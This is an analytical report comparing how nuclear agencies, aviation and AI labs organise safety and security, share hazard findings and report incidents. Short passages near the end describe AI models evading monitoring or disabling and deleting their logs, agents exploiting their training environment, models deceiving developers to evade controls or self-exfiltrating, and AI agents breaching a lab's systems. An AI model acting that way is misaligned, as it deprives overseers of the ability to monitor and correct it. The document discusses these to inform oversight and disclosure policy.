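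These are good reasons for safety and security staff to work together, but a joint project team could have assessed the carbon dioxide vaults without a merger. The department also tried to prevent priority capture. About 45% of the new office would work on health and safety, 45% on security and 10% on support. When staff asked whether safety would get lost in a security organisation, the department said the two would be "equal partners".

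But some of the old offices' work went elsewhere. The specialist posts that helped the programme offices review the safety analyses of nuclear facilities moved into those offices. Responsibility for environmental impact reviews went to the department's lawyers, and two laboratories went to the offices for nuclear energy and science. The department said it was moving each function to where it belonged and eliminating none.

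The merger also changed who was in charge. An assistant secretary, appointed by the president with the Senate's approval, had led the old safety office. The head of HSS would instead be a career official, who could stay on when administrations changed.

### Objections to the plan

Members of both parties opposed the merger. Governors Bill Richardson of New Mexico, a former energy secretary, and Chris Gregoire of Washington wrote that no outside study had found the safety office ineffective. Claims Journal (2006) also reported that Jim Bunning, a Republican senator, called the plan "just plain stupid" and feared that health and safety would get lost.

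Bunning and the Democratic senator Edward Kennedy objected to the plan in a *Letter to U.S. Department of Energy Secretary Samuel W. Bodman* (2006). They argued that safety would receive less attention without its own assistant secretary, and noted that contractors were then preparing for a new worker safety rule that gave the assistant secretary specific duties. The president of the steelworkers' union objected that the merged office's head would not be accountable to Congress, according to *Opposition Grows To DOE's Plan To Eliminate Worker Safety Office* (2006). Three former heads of the safety office also opposed the plan.

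The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that advises the department, took no position on the merger. But Eggenberger (2006) wrote on its behalf that safety duties might disappear or go to offices without the necessary expertise. He asked for a list showing where each duty would go and whether the people there could do it.

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, neither supported nor opposed the merger. In its letter to Bodman, POGO called the reorganisation a distraction from the shortage of qualified safety staff and listed recent accidents at the Los Alamos laboratory, including one in which a hose came loose and contaminated several workers with plutonium. It was less worried about losing the assistant secretary. Under the previous three administrations, it wrote, assistant secretaries had not had regular contact with the energy secretary,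 while the head of the security office had more. A safety office with a lower formal rank could therefore have more influence, at least while its head had the secretary's attention.

### What GAO's auditors found

GAO began its audit in April 2007, about six months after HSS started work, and published the results in October 2008. It judged HSS against five things that it thought any independent overseer of nuclear safety needed:

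| What an overseer needs | What GAO found at HSS |
|---|---|
| Independence from the programme offices | HSS did not review safety analyses for new facilities, had no staff based at the sites, and had a head of lower rank than the heads of the programme offices |
| Technical expertise | More than 20 nuclear safety review posts in a predecessor office did not exist in HSS, which also had four vacancies for nuclear safety specialists |
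| Ability to review sites and get problems fixed | HSS did not know that 31 of 205 high-hazard facilities lacked safety analyses meeting the rules set in 2001, and 8 of 22 sites had gone five years without an inspection |
| Power to enforce the rules | HSS could fine contractors, but 9 of the 25 most common violations were at least as frequent in 2007 as in 2005 |
| Public access to its reports | The public generally could not read the inspection reports |

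The missing safety analyses matter because they describe what could go wrong at a facility and which controls should prevent it. Los Alamos was still operating one laboratory building under an analysis from 1998. In 2007 the Safety Board warned that the building posed a significant risk to workers and the public, partly because radioactive material might escape from it in an accident.

Facilities could also get temporary permission to depart from their approved analysis, so that an unexpected problem would not force them to shut down. GAO found that 67 of the 205 facilities had at least one such permission. On average, these permissions were already 340 days old, and the department expected them to last 930 days in total.

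The merger doesn't seem to have made inspections much rarer. GAO's year-by-year list shows 64 inspections from 1995 to 2006, just over five a year. HSS carried out four in 2007, its first full year, or five counting one at Los Alamos that the department said GAO had left out. The eight sites did go without an inspection from 2003 to 2007, but HSS existed for only the last 15 months of that period. Three of the eight no longer had any high-hazard facilities by the end of it. The other five had 15 such facilities between them, about 7% of the total.

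One of the neglected sites was the Office of River Protection at Hanford, in Washington state, where contractors manage tanks of radioactive waste. It had received only one regular inspection since 1995. In July 2007, about 85 gallons of highly radioactive material spilled there. HSS investigated and found five problems essentially the same as those the department had penalised the same contractor for in 2005. HSS could evidently identify the problems, but the earlier penalty had not made the contractor fix them.

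### The department's reply

The department called GAO's draft "fundamentally flawed". It objected mainly that GAO had examined HSS in isolation, even though the programme offices had the main responsibility for safety. Those offices had more than 180 representatives at nuclear facilities, while the old safety office had never had more than 32 people at the sites, not all of whom had worked on nuclear safety. The department also argued that its facilities differ so much that site staff can review a facility's safety analysis better than headquarters staff can.

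GAO replied that the representatives also had to help the programme offices reach their goals at a reasonable cost, so they could not replace people whose only job was safety. A large staff at the sites will notice more than an inspector who visits every three years, but a representative who wants to stop work has to persuade a manager who is also responsible for the schedule.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had recently studied this arrangement at a waste treatment plant under construction at Hanford. It found that department staff who acted as both owner and regulator spent less time on safety than the commission's staff would have. It also concluded that the department's system would protect the public adequately "if properly implemented". GAO left this second finding out of its draft, and added it after the department quoted it in objection.

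The department also questioned the enforcement figures, because contractors report their own violations and a rise may only mean that they are looking harder for them. It added that every site had an approved safety analysis, though some analyses did not yet meet the newer standard.

The department accepted, at least in part, three of GAO's five recommendations: to monitor the safety analyses, strengthen enforcement and publish unclassified reports. It rejected the other two, which called for HSS to approve safety analyses and station staff at the sites. It argued, among other things, that if HSS helped approve a safety analysis, it would later be inspecting its own work. GAO then softened both recommendations, asking only that HSS review the analyses and be present at the sites more often.

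### How far the merger was to blame

GAO mostly blamed the department's practice, begun long before 2006, of moving safety duties and staff to the programme offices. In 1985 the old safety office could shut down a dangerous facility, and new safety analyses needed its approval. By 1993 it no longer routinely reviewed the analyses of defence facilities. The office first placed its own representatives at sites in 1988, and within months their reports helped persuade the energy secretary to shut down some production facilities temporarily. The department abolished these posts in 1999, partly because it thought they duplicated the programme offices' work. The limits on public access came after the September 2001 attacks, and GAO said that forming HSS had not caused them.

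That leaves two of GAO's criticisms that clearly date from 2006, the loss of the 20 or so reviewers and the lower rank of the office's head. Merging safety with security required neither change. The department could have kept the reviewers when it merged the offices, and it could also have moved them without a merger.

The critics were therefore right that the independent safety office would lose something, but it lost the reviewers' posts to the programme offices, not to the security side of HSS. The promise of an equal split could not prevent this. If an office with 100 safety staff and 100 security staff sends 20 of each elsewhere, the split is still equal, but the office loses a fifth of its safety staff, possibly including the only people who could do a particular job.

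OpenAI made a similar move in 2026 when it put its safety and research teams under one vice president. Both reorganizations had a sensible reason, to bring safety expertise closer to the work, but both left people who judge whether something is safe reporting to managers responsible for getting it built. A lab could make this mistake whether or not it merged safety with security.

GAO's audit can't show whether the merger achieved what the department wanted. The audit covered only nuclear safety, and none of its five criteria concerns how well safety and security staff work together. HSS could have assessed carbon dioxide vaults very well and still have fallen short on all five criteria.

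Accident and violation figures would not show whether the merger worked either. Contractors reported fewer nuclear safety violations after it, 164 in 2007 compared with 235 in 2006, but HSS officials thought that some contractors had become reluctant to report and that others were busy with new duties to report worker safety problems. Even if violations really fell, the department had combined two fields, moved specialists out, replaced a political appointee with a career official, and put safety inspectors in the same office as the people who wrote the safety rules, all at once. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell which of these changes had an effect.

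### The break-in at Y-12

The best-known failure during HSS's lifetime was a security breach at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee. On 28 July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, broke in and reached the building that holds most of the country's stockpile of highly enriched uranium. Guards ignored the alarms because false alarms were routine and cameras were broken, according to POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*. Oak Ridge Today, a local news site, reported that one important camera had been out of order for about six months. When the activists hammered on the walls, guards assumed they were maintenance workers.

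The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) described "multiple system failures on several levels". It criticised the plant's poor response to the alarms and its over-reliance on compensatory measures, which are temporary substitutes for equipment or controls that aren't working. GAO had found a similar problem in nuclear safety four years earlier, when a third of the high-hazard facilities were operating under temporary permissions. An office that covered both safety and security was well placed to notice that temporary fixes were lasting too long in both.

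The private company Babcock & Wilcox ran Y-12 for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the department's nuclear weapons agency. According to POGO's *Break-In Reveals "Ineptitude" at Nuke Facility, Probe Finds*, the Inspector General wrote that "contractor governance and Federal oversight" had missed early signs of trouble. "Federal oversight" could refer to NNSA, which supervised the contractor, to HSS, which was supposed to check them both, or to both agencies.

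After the breach, one guard and the plant contractor's chief operating officer lost their jobs, and at least three managers of the guard force were replaced. NNSA asked a general, Sandra Finan, to assess how it organised security and oversight. Energy Secretary Steven Chu ordered HSS to carry out an independent review, according to Oak Ridge Today's *Federal official says Y-12 security breach demands swift, strong action* (2012). A heavily redacted copy of that review, released after a Freedom of Information Act request, supported the other inquiries' conclusions, according to ExchangeMonitor's *HSS Report Reveals Details About Y-12 Security Breach*.

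HSS was independent of the plant and of NNSA, but it also wrote the department's security rules. If the rules had contributed to the break-in, for example by allowing cameras to stay broken for too long, HSS would have had to criticise its own work.

HSS began inspecting Y-12 on 27 August and planned to give the guards a written test. Two days later, an official found a copy of the test in a guard company's patrol car. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) confirmed that the answers had leaked too. Security Magazine reported that the Inspector General, in a draft, partly blamed NNSA's "eyes on, hands off" approach to supervising contractors.

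The Y-12 break-in is weak evidence about whether merging safety and security offices works. The merged office, HSS, did not prevent the break-in, but a separate security office would have depended on the same contractor to repair the camera and respond to the alarms.

### The split of 2014

In February 2014 the department announced that it would dissolve HSS, and in May two offices replaced it, both covering safety and security. One, under an associate under secretary, writes the rules and helps the programme offices follow them. The other, now called the Office of Enterprise Assessments, inspects sites and penalises contractors. It reports directly to the secretary's office, which keeps it separate from the people who write the rules, as the Department of Energy's *About the Office of Enterprise Assessments* explains.

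Podonsky, who had led HSS throughout and now took over the inspection office, gave the reasons in an interview with a trade publication (Jacobson, *DOE's Podonsky, Moury on New Safety/Security Approach*, 2014). He said that writing rules and then inspecting against them created a "natural conflict of interest". The energy secretary, he said, wanted an organisation that assessed more and assisted less, and did not want the sites to confuse oversight with policy.

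In 2006 the department considered it an advantage to have rule-writers and inspectors in the same office. It had put them together for security in 2004, regarded the result as a success and wanted to do the same for safety, where inspectors worked in a different office from the people who wrote most of the rules. The 2014 reorganisation separated rule-writers from inspectors again, in both safety and security.

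The department did not return to separate offices for safety and security, although that would have been an obvious step if it had thought that combining them was the mistake. It strengthened security separately by appointing chief security officers and setting up a committee to develop security strategy (ExchangeMonitor's *Dept. of Energy Fills New Chief Security Officer Positions*). The decision not to return to separate offices is some evidence that the people who had worked with a combined office found it tolerable. But they may also have wanted to avoid a larger upheaval, and Podonsky was not a neutral judge of an office he had run for almost eight years.

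Even the smaller change caused delays. In June 2014 Podonsky said that setting up the new office was slowing down investigations of contractors (Jacobson and Nartker, 2014, *DOE Safety and Security Reorg. Slowing Down Enforcement Actions, Official Says*). Some of these investigations already took up to two years. A lab that reorganised its safety and security staff while training a new model could face similar delays, and most models stay current for less than two years.

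## Does secrecy for security keep people from learning about hazards?

GAO's auditors found that after the September 2001 attacks, the US Energy Department stopped most outsiders from reading its safety inspection reports. This may have made sabotage harder, but it also meant fewer people could notice a hazard. A lab that merges safety and security has to make the same trade-off, because people in safety learn to share information and people in security learn to restrict it.

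According to the IAEA's 2010 report, safety staff at nuclear plants normally share what they know. If a valve sticks at one plant, engineers elsewhere can then check theirs before one causes an accident. Security staff normally share information with only a small group, so that descriptions of barriers and weak points do not reach an attacker. They also have a reason to keep quiet about past attacks, since publicity may encourage imitators.

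Both rules have exceptions. The public needs some general information about security, and some safety information could help attackers. For example, a probabilistic safety analysis, which calculates how combinations of failures could lead to a serious accident, could show a terrorist which equipment to destroy. An ordinary fault can also expose a weakness that an attacker could use, and the plant may then have to limit who hears about it.

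A manager therefore can't decide whether to share a document based only on which department wrote it. If a lab's safety staff find a way of phrasing questions that gets a model to help with a dangerous experiment, the people who train the next model need to know about it, but a written description of it would also show people how to misuse the model.

### A confidential plan for losing power

On 25 February 2002 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered American plants to prepare for attacks like those of 11 September 2001. Section B.5.b of the order dealt with the loss of a large part of a plant to fire or explosion. It required operators to find ways to use readily available equipment to keep cooling the reactor and its pool of used fuel, and to keep the containment working.

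The NRC's *The Evolution of Mitigating Measures For Large Fire and Explosions*, an internal history, describes the requirement as covering fires and explosions "from any cause". The Asahi Shimbun's *NISA kept U.S. plans for nuke plant failure to itself* reports that, under guidance from 2006, plants were to keep portable batteries and compressed air, write instructions for working vent valves and cooling systems by hand, and train operators to follow them. These preparations would also help after an earthquake or a flood. But the NRC kept the details confidential because the order was a response to terrorism.

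American operators did get the details, but still took almost seven years to finish. They disagreed with the NRC about what counted as "readily available", and inspectors who visited every site in 2002 and 2003 found that plants had interpreted the order very differently. The disagreement stopped mattering in 2006, when the industry offered to buy portable pumps that the order would not have required. Inspectors finished checking the measures in December 2008, when some plants still had to correct their procedures or train staff. In March 2009 the NRC turned the requirement into a general rule (Federal Register, 2009).

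Japan's regulator at the time, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), heard about the measures at briefings in the United States in 2006 and 2008. The Americans gave the visitors nothing in writing, did not let them take notes, and forbade them to tell outsiders, including the companies that ran Japan's nuclear plants. A NISA official gave this account in The Japan Times' *NRC briefed NISA on contingencies Tepco in dark* (2012) and said the agency had obeyed.

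Only a handful of senior NISA officials had access to the plans. The Asahi Shimbun's *State secrets law raises concern about safety of nuclear power plants* reports that the section chief in charge of such measures was not one of them. NISA also did not tell the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, even though it oversaw protection against terrorism.

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut off almost all power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Three reactors melted down. Just after midnight on 12 March, the plant's director ordered preparations for venting reactor 1. Technicians working by flashlight spent much of the next 14 hours confirming procedures and looking for equipment, and did not get the valves open until about 2.30 that afternoon. An hour later, a hydrogen explosion blew the reactor building apart.

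The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) concluded that the accident "may have been preventable" if NISA had passed on the B.5.b measures and TEPCO had adopted them.

The inquiry's timeline suggests that the measures would have helped some reactors more than others. TEPCO calculated that core damage in reactor 1 began about three hours after the tsunami, long before the order to vent it. Even a trained crew would have had to act very fast. Core damage began after about 43 hours in reactor 3 and about 76 hours in reactor 2, so portable equipment would have had a much better chance there.

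### Why NISA told nobody

There is good evidence that NISA would have done little even without the American conditions. The Asahi Shimbun reported that the agency considered how to apply the measures in Japan but notified nobody, because it did not see a total power failure as an imminent threat. The parliamentary inquiry found that NISA had told operators they need not plan for such a failure, and had then asked them to write the justification for that position. Given this attitude, NISA had no strong reason to ask Washington for permission to share the plans.

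NISA could also have kept its promise and still ordered every plant to store portable batteries and practise opening vent valves by hand, without mentioning aircraft, terrorists or the NRC. An attacker would have learned very little from such an order. A TEPCO official told The Asahi Shimbun that the company could have acted if it had received instructions about the equipment.

TEPCO had its own chances to learn about the measures. In *How Did We Come to Know about B.5.b?* (2012), written for a committee monitoring its reforms, TEPCO lists public documents that could have alerted it and admits that the measures passed its "unobservant eyes many times". One document was a study for the US Congress that recommended water sprays for damaged fuel pools. Another was an April 2008 Federal Register notice about the planned American rule, published almost three years before the tsunami.

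Secrecy cannot explain why TEPCO overlooked documents that anyone could read. These clues are easier to recognise in hindsight, though, and a company explaining itself to a reform committee has a reason to sound contrite.

Reputation probably also mattered. The inquiry found that TEPCO resisted new safety rules partly because they might weaken its position in lawsuits, and that the regulators had committed themselves to the idea that nuclear plants were safe. Requiring equipment for a total blackout would have meant NISA admitting that one could happen.

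So secrecy was probably not the main reason NISA did nothing, but it made doing nothing easier. It kept the plans from people who might have argued for them, and nobody outside could ask NISA why it had not acted. The NRC released its history of the measures on 28 June 2011 (NRC online library, *Mitigating Strategies History Document*, 2011), too late to help at Fukushima.

NISA also applied need-to-know badly, since the section chief's work required the plans. Some invented numbers show why the choice of people matters. Suppose that each person who hears a secret has a 0.1% chance of leaking it, and a 3% chance of seeing that it has a wider use and doing something about it. If *n* people hear it and each acts independently, the chance that at least one does something with individual probability *p* is

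$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

| People told | Chance of a leak | Chance that someone acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 14% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 95% |

Telling a hundred people instead of five makes it much more likely that someone acts, but it also makes a leak about twenty times as likely. Suppose instead that only five people are told, and one of them is responsible for emergency equipment and has a 60% chance of acting. The chance that someone acts then rises from 14% to about 65%, and a leak is no more likely.

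People can also miss a warning that nobody is keeping secret. On the first evening of the Fukushima accident, an engineer announced over a microphone in the emergency headquarters that water in reactor 1 could fall to the top of the fuel within an hour. The plant's director later said that he had not heard this. *The Logistics of Responding to a Nuclear Emergency* (Kobayashi 2026) describes team leaders competing for the microphone and giving routine news, such as that someone was arranging buses.

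Kobayashi also gives an example in which secrecy seems to have done more harm. During the crisis, the government, the military and TEPCO drew up worst-case scenarios that they did not share. Kobayashi thinks this partly explains why Japan has had so little debate about how soldiers and power companies should divide the work in a nuclear disaster. They held their first joint exercise eight years after the accident.

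### What the Chernobyl operators did not know

Soviet engineers had warnings about the reactor at Chernobyl long before it exploded in 1986. In 1975 a reactor of the same type, the RBMK, suffered fuel damage at the Leningrad plant and released radioactive material. The lessons did not reach the operators at Chernobyl. In 1983 tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania also showed that the control rods, which were supposed to shut the reactor down, briefly raised its power in some conditions as they went in.

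*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by the IAEA advisory group that later wrote the 2010 report, explains that the reactor's designers told other plants about the Ignalina finding and said they would make changes, but had not made the changes at Chernobyl by 1986. Many people apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never arise, but they did on the night of the accident, when the operators pressed the shutdown button.

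Secrecy does not explain the failure to act on the Ignalina finding, because the designers had passed it on. As with NISA, people knew about a hazard and judged it too unlikely to matter. The Leningrad case is less clear, because military secrecy, rivalry between ministries and embarrassment could all have kept its lessons from spreading. The ministry that ran the plant also built nuclear weapons, a different ministry ran Chernobyl, and Soviet officials routinely concealed accidents.

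Whatever the motive, keeping the fault from the operators was also bad for security, and it protected the design's reputation more than the reactor. A saboteur might have used the fault, but the operators were already in the control room and were far more likely to trigger it by accident.

### Sharing a lesson without the weak point

Organisations can often share security lessons without revealing how to attack them. *Time for an Integrated Approach to Nuclear Risk Management*, a paper from the Asan Plenum policy conference, blames the slow exchange of good security practice on an "unjustified belief" that it would involve classified information. Nuclear plants can tell each other how they train guards or how their boards oversee security while keeping each site's layout secret.

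Regulators can do something similar. Advisers to Japan's current regulator, the NRA, recommend being as open as possible about security and withholding only details that could reveal a vulnerability. They point to the NRC, which typically announces that it found a security problem at a plant and that the plant dealt with it immediately, but doesn't describe the problem. The public can then see how often problems occur. Engineers at other plants can't tell from the announcement whether their plant has the same weakness, so the NRC has to separately contact any plant that might.

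Some knowledge is harder to separate into what can be shared and what must stay secret. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies American efforts to help other nuclear powers keep their weapons and materials safe and secure. He argues that the difficulty of sharing such knowledge depends heavily on how complex the technology is. One country can pass on a simple idea in a speech, but complex systems require scientists from both countries to work together and build trust, and they may reveal more than they intended. On this account, the amount of detail a recipient needs matters more than whether the technique counts as safety or security.

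Computer security has a routine, called coordinated disclosure, for releasing details that are dangerous but necessary. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and agrees on a period, often 90 days, for fixing it. The details then become public, so that users know why they should install the fix and other developers can look for the same mistake. Without a deadline, companies may put off the work. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that public disclosure made a company about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

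This is a good reason to doubt that security always requires silence, but the method depends on a fix being available soon. With B.5.b, the NRC similarly told American operators first and published a general rule after its inspectors had visited every plant. That took seven years rather than 90 days, and the NRC did not tell the companies running similar reactors in Japan. Even in software, the safe period is getting shorter as attackers get faster.

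An AI lab may have no complete fix for a dangerous behaviour in a model, and it cannot recall weights it has already published. It can still warn people about the behaviour without telling them all how to produce it. Suppose researchers discover that a model switches off its monitoring whenever the log file is full. They can tell every team to test its monitoring with a full log, and give the exact prompts that produced the behaviour only to the people who have to reproduce it. This warning is useful to other labs too, and would be of little use to a thief.

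### What AI labs have kept to themselves

The labs have good reasons to restrict information. Early in 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details from a forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI built its models. Metz (2024) revealed the breach in the New York Times article *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too*. Executives had told the staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI, because the intruder had taken no customer data and they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

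Some silence was reasonable while OpenAI was closing the route the intruder had used. It is less clear what the company protected by saying nothing publicly for more than a year, when other labs could have learned that staff forums were a target. Embarrassment is a plausible motive, though there is no direct evidence of it. Staff heard about the breach, so it was mainly people outside the company who missed the chance to learn from it.

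By 2025 OpenAI was also restricting information inside the company. *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* (Financial Times, 2025) described a practice called "tenting", in which only approved employees can discuss a sensitive project. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff had to check that a colleague was in the same tent before discussing the model in a shared office. The company also kept some of its technology on computers disconnected from outside networks.

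Two incidents in October 2026 will probably encourage other labs to do the same. Researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in less than 12 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*. The agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact details but no weights, source code or conversations with its models. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk and breaking the rules of its flaw-reporting programme. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

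The same month, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* reported that the company had found no sign of access to model weights. The engineer pleaded not guilty.

In all three cases the information at risk included what employees wrote or said to each other. Stronger protection for the weights would not have kept those exchanges secret, so a lab's security staff will want to limit who can take part in sensitive conversations. But such conversations, along with formal incident reports, are how one team learns of a worrying result in another. A researcher may mention over lunch that a model has started deleting its logs, and a colleague on a different project may realise that hers does the same.

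Under a system of tents, alignment researchers who compare behaviour across models would lose access to models outside their own tent. Engineers who build monitoring systems might not hear how a new model evades those systems. Directors would depend more on executives to choose what they see. Outside the lab, evaluators might receive a model without the internal results that would help them decide where to look, and competitors could repeat a mistake the lab had already made.

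There is little evidence of how often this happens. No published case seems to show that a lab's need-to-know rules kept a safety finding from someone who could have used it to prevent harm. Such a case would be hard to detect because people who never received a finding may not know it exists.

Weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, agents in one of OpenAI's training runs had learned to exploit their environment. If the people who prepared the July test knew this, they did not act on it strongly enough. If they didn't know, OpenAI needs to find out whether a restriction kept it from them or nobody thought to tell them, because looser access rules would help only if a restriction was the cause. The published outside investigation suggests that a lab can share a good deal about a serious failure when it wants to.

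There is better evidence that labs have kept employees quiet for reasons unrelated to security. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, complaining that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to deal with them. OpenAI had also made some departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it, which do nothing to prevent theft. It dropped these agreements after journalists reported on them.

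A lab could make it harder to confuse these motives by requiring a reason for each restriction on a safety finding. Whoever imposes the restriction would write down how an attacker could use the information and which teams might have the same problem. Those teams would then get a usable version without the dangerous details. If security staff could not explain how the finding would help an attacker, the restriction would lapse. If nobody could write a useful version without those details, someone with authority over both safety and security would have to decide which risk to take.

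## Can one reporting system handle accidents and attacks?

A lab can decide who should see a safety finding only after somebody has reported it. To learn from accidents, it needs many candid reports, including some about near misses. The person who knows most about a mistake is often the one who made it, so the lab has to protect that person from punishment.

Speed matters more for attacks than for accidents. Investigators want to hear about an attack within minutes, before anyone alters the evidence. They also want few people to know, because the intruder may be reading staff messages or may work at the lab. If the case leads to a prosecution, the person who reported the attack may have to testify.

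A rule that suits one kind of report can therefore be harmful for the other. For example, destroying the original report protects a pilot who admits a mistake, but it would destroy evidence against a thief.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport in Virginia hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines' pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

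The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975, but pilots had good reason not to confess to the agency that punishes them for breaking its rules. So the FAA arranged for NASA, which has no such power over pilots, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System from April 1976. NASA's analysts may not also work for the FAA or an airline.

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explain how the system handles a report:

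1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA a report, with their name and contact details on a separate strip.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, they warn the people who can fix it, without giving any names.
3. An analyst may phone the reporter to clear up details.
4. NASA removes everything that could identify the reporter or anyone else involved. It sends the strip back as proof of filing and keeps no copy.
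5. NASA enters some reports in a public database and destroys the originals.

The FAA promises not to use these reports to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it will still not fine or suspend a pilot who reported the violation to NASA within ten days, as long as the violation was unintentional, did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and was the pilot's first on record in five years.

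NASA received 11,992 reports in June 2026, according to NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), and has received more than 2.3 million since 1976. Some reporters probably just want protection from a fine. NASA does not check whether the reports are true, and nobody can count the accidents they have prevented. But some reports lead to fixes. After one alert in 2023, for example, Los Angeles airport decided to enlarge and move a painted cross so that pilots would not think the area was in use.

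Most people who file aviation reports have already told their employer. In its *Supporting Statement* for renewing the programme in 2025, NASA expected about 126,000 aviation reports a year, and expected airlines to forward 107,100 of them (85%) from their own reporting systems. So a lab may not need an outside body to receive its staff's reports. But airline employees have the FAA's promise about penalties, and no regulator has made a similar promise to people who work at AI labs.

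NASA's system keeps names confidential when people report hazards and near misses, but not when they report attacks or accidents. Its analysts screen each report and send any that describe crimes, such as hijackings and bomb threats, to the Justice Department and the FAA with the names attached. They also send accident reports, with names, to the FAA and the board that investigates crashes.

This works in aviation because a pilot can usually tell a hijacking from a navigation error. But an engineer who finds something odd in an AI agent's log often can't tell whether an attacker was involved, so they would have to report it without knowing whether the promise of confidentiality applied.

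### One phone call from a nuclear plant

American nuclear plants report both accidents and attacks to the same Nuclear Regulatory Commission operations centre. *Notification of physical security events*, a federal regulation, requires a plant to call within 15 minutes of starting to respond to an actual or imminent attack, and within four hours of discovering that an unauthorised person has entered a protected area.

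For computers, the eCFR's *Cyber security event notifications* sets these deadlines:

| What the plant discovers | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A cyberattack that harmed safety, security or emergency functions | 1 hour |
| A cyberattack that could have harmed them | 4 hours |
| An actual or suspected cyberattack by someone with access to the systems | 4 hours |
| Signs that someone may be planning a cyberattack | 8 hours |

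Under the second row, the plant must report some near misses, which is unusual for attacks. It must also record cybersecurity weaknesses within 24 hours in its corrective action programme, the system it uses to track other faults.

Safety events have their own deadlines. If one event falls under both sets of rules, the plant can make a single call, as long as it tells the NRC which rules apply. It can also retract a report of a physical attack if, for instance, the police later find that nobody had a malicious motive. Staff therefore don't have to determine the cause before they call.

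The NRC's public reports give less detail about security events than about safety events. In February 2026 operators at the Hatch plant in Georgia shut down a reactor by hand. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 02, 2026* gives the reactor's power level, the reason for the shutdown and the systems used to cool the reactor afterwards. A month earlier, the Comanche Peak plant in Texas declared a low-level emergency for 77 minutes. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for January 27, 2026* describes the cause only as "a security event".

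The NRC treats inspection results similarly. The *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* counts 64 security findings in 2025, 57 of them in the least serious of four grades. It also lists 33 mock attacks, in which the defence was ineffective twice and marginal once. The NRC keeps the details of each finding in a separate, unpublished document, as it usually does with security problems.

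The totals are hard to interpret when nothing else is published. Security findings fell by 48% from 2024 to 2025, while the number of inspections fell by 10% because of a lapse in government funding. The NRC attributes most of the drop in findings to fewer problems in areas such as cybersecurity and access control, and to a change in how it inspects. Outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from better security and how much from inspectors checking less.

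The NRC's system is good evidence that one office can receive both kinds of report and treat them differently. It doesn't show that people will be candid with such an office, because the law requires companies to make the calls. A technician who would tell NASA about leaving a gate open at an airport might not want to tell the NRC about doing the same at a nuclear plant.

### What AI laws require labs to report

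New rules in California, New York and Europe also give each lab one place to report serious incidents of both kinds:

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

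Under SB 53, a lab has to report a "critical safety incident". There are four kinds:

- Someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The lab loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives the lab to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

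A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* lists the causes as help with weapons of mass destruction, crimes a model commits autonomously, and loss of control.

In California, labs report weight theft and loss of control through the same channel, but few thefts will go through it. A lab does not have to report a theft as a critical safety incident if nobody was hurt, even if spies copied its most capable model. By contrast, a model that deceives its developer can be reportable before it harms anyone.

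The EU code covers theft better. Its five-day deadline applies to serious cybersecurity breaches, including both "exfiltration" of weights, where someone else copies them out, and "self-exfiltration", where the model does. A lab that finds its weights on an unfamiliar server can report this before it knows who or what put them there.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. It shares some key definitions with the Californian law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm Fisher Phillips explains that the 72 hours run from when the lab determines that an incident has occurred. IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, says a report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved a model in internal use. None of these items requires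 the lab to know whether an attacker was involved. The new office can accept federal rules as an alternative reporting standard, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

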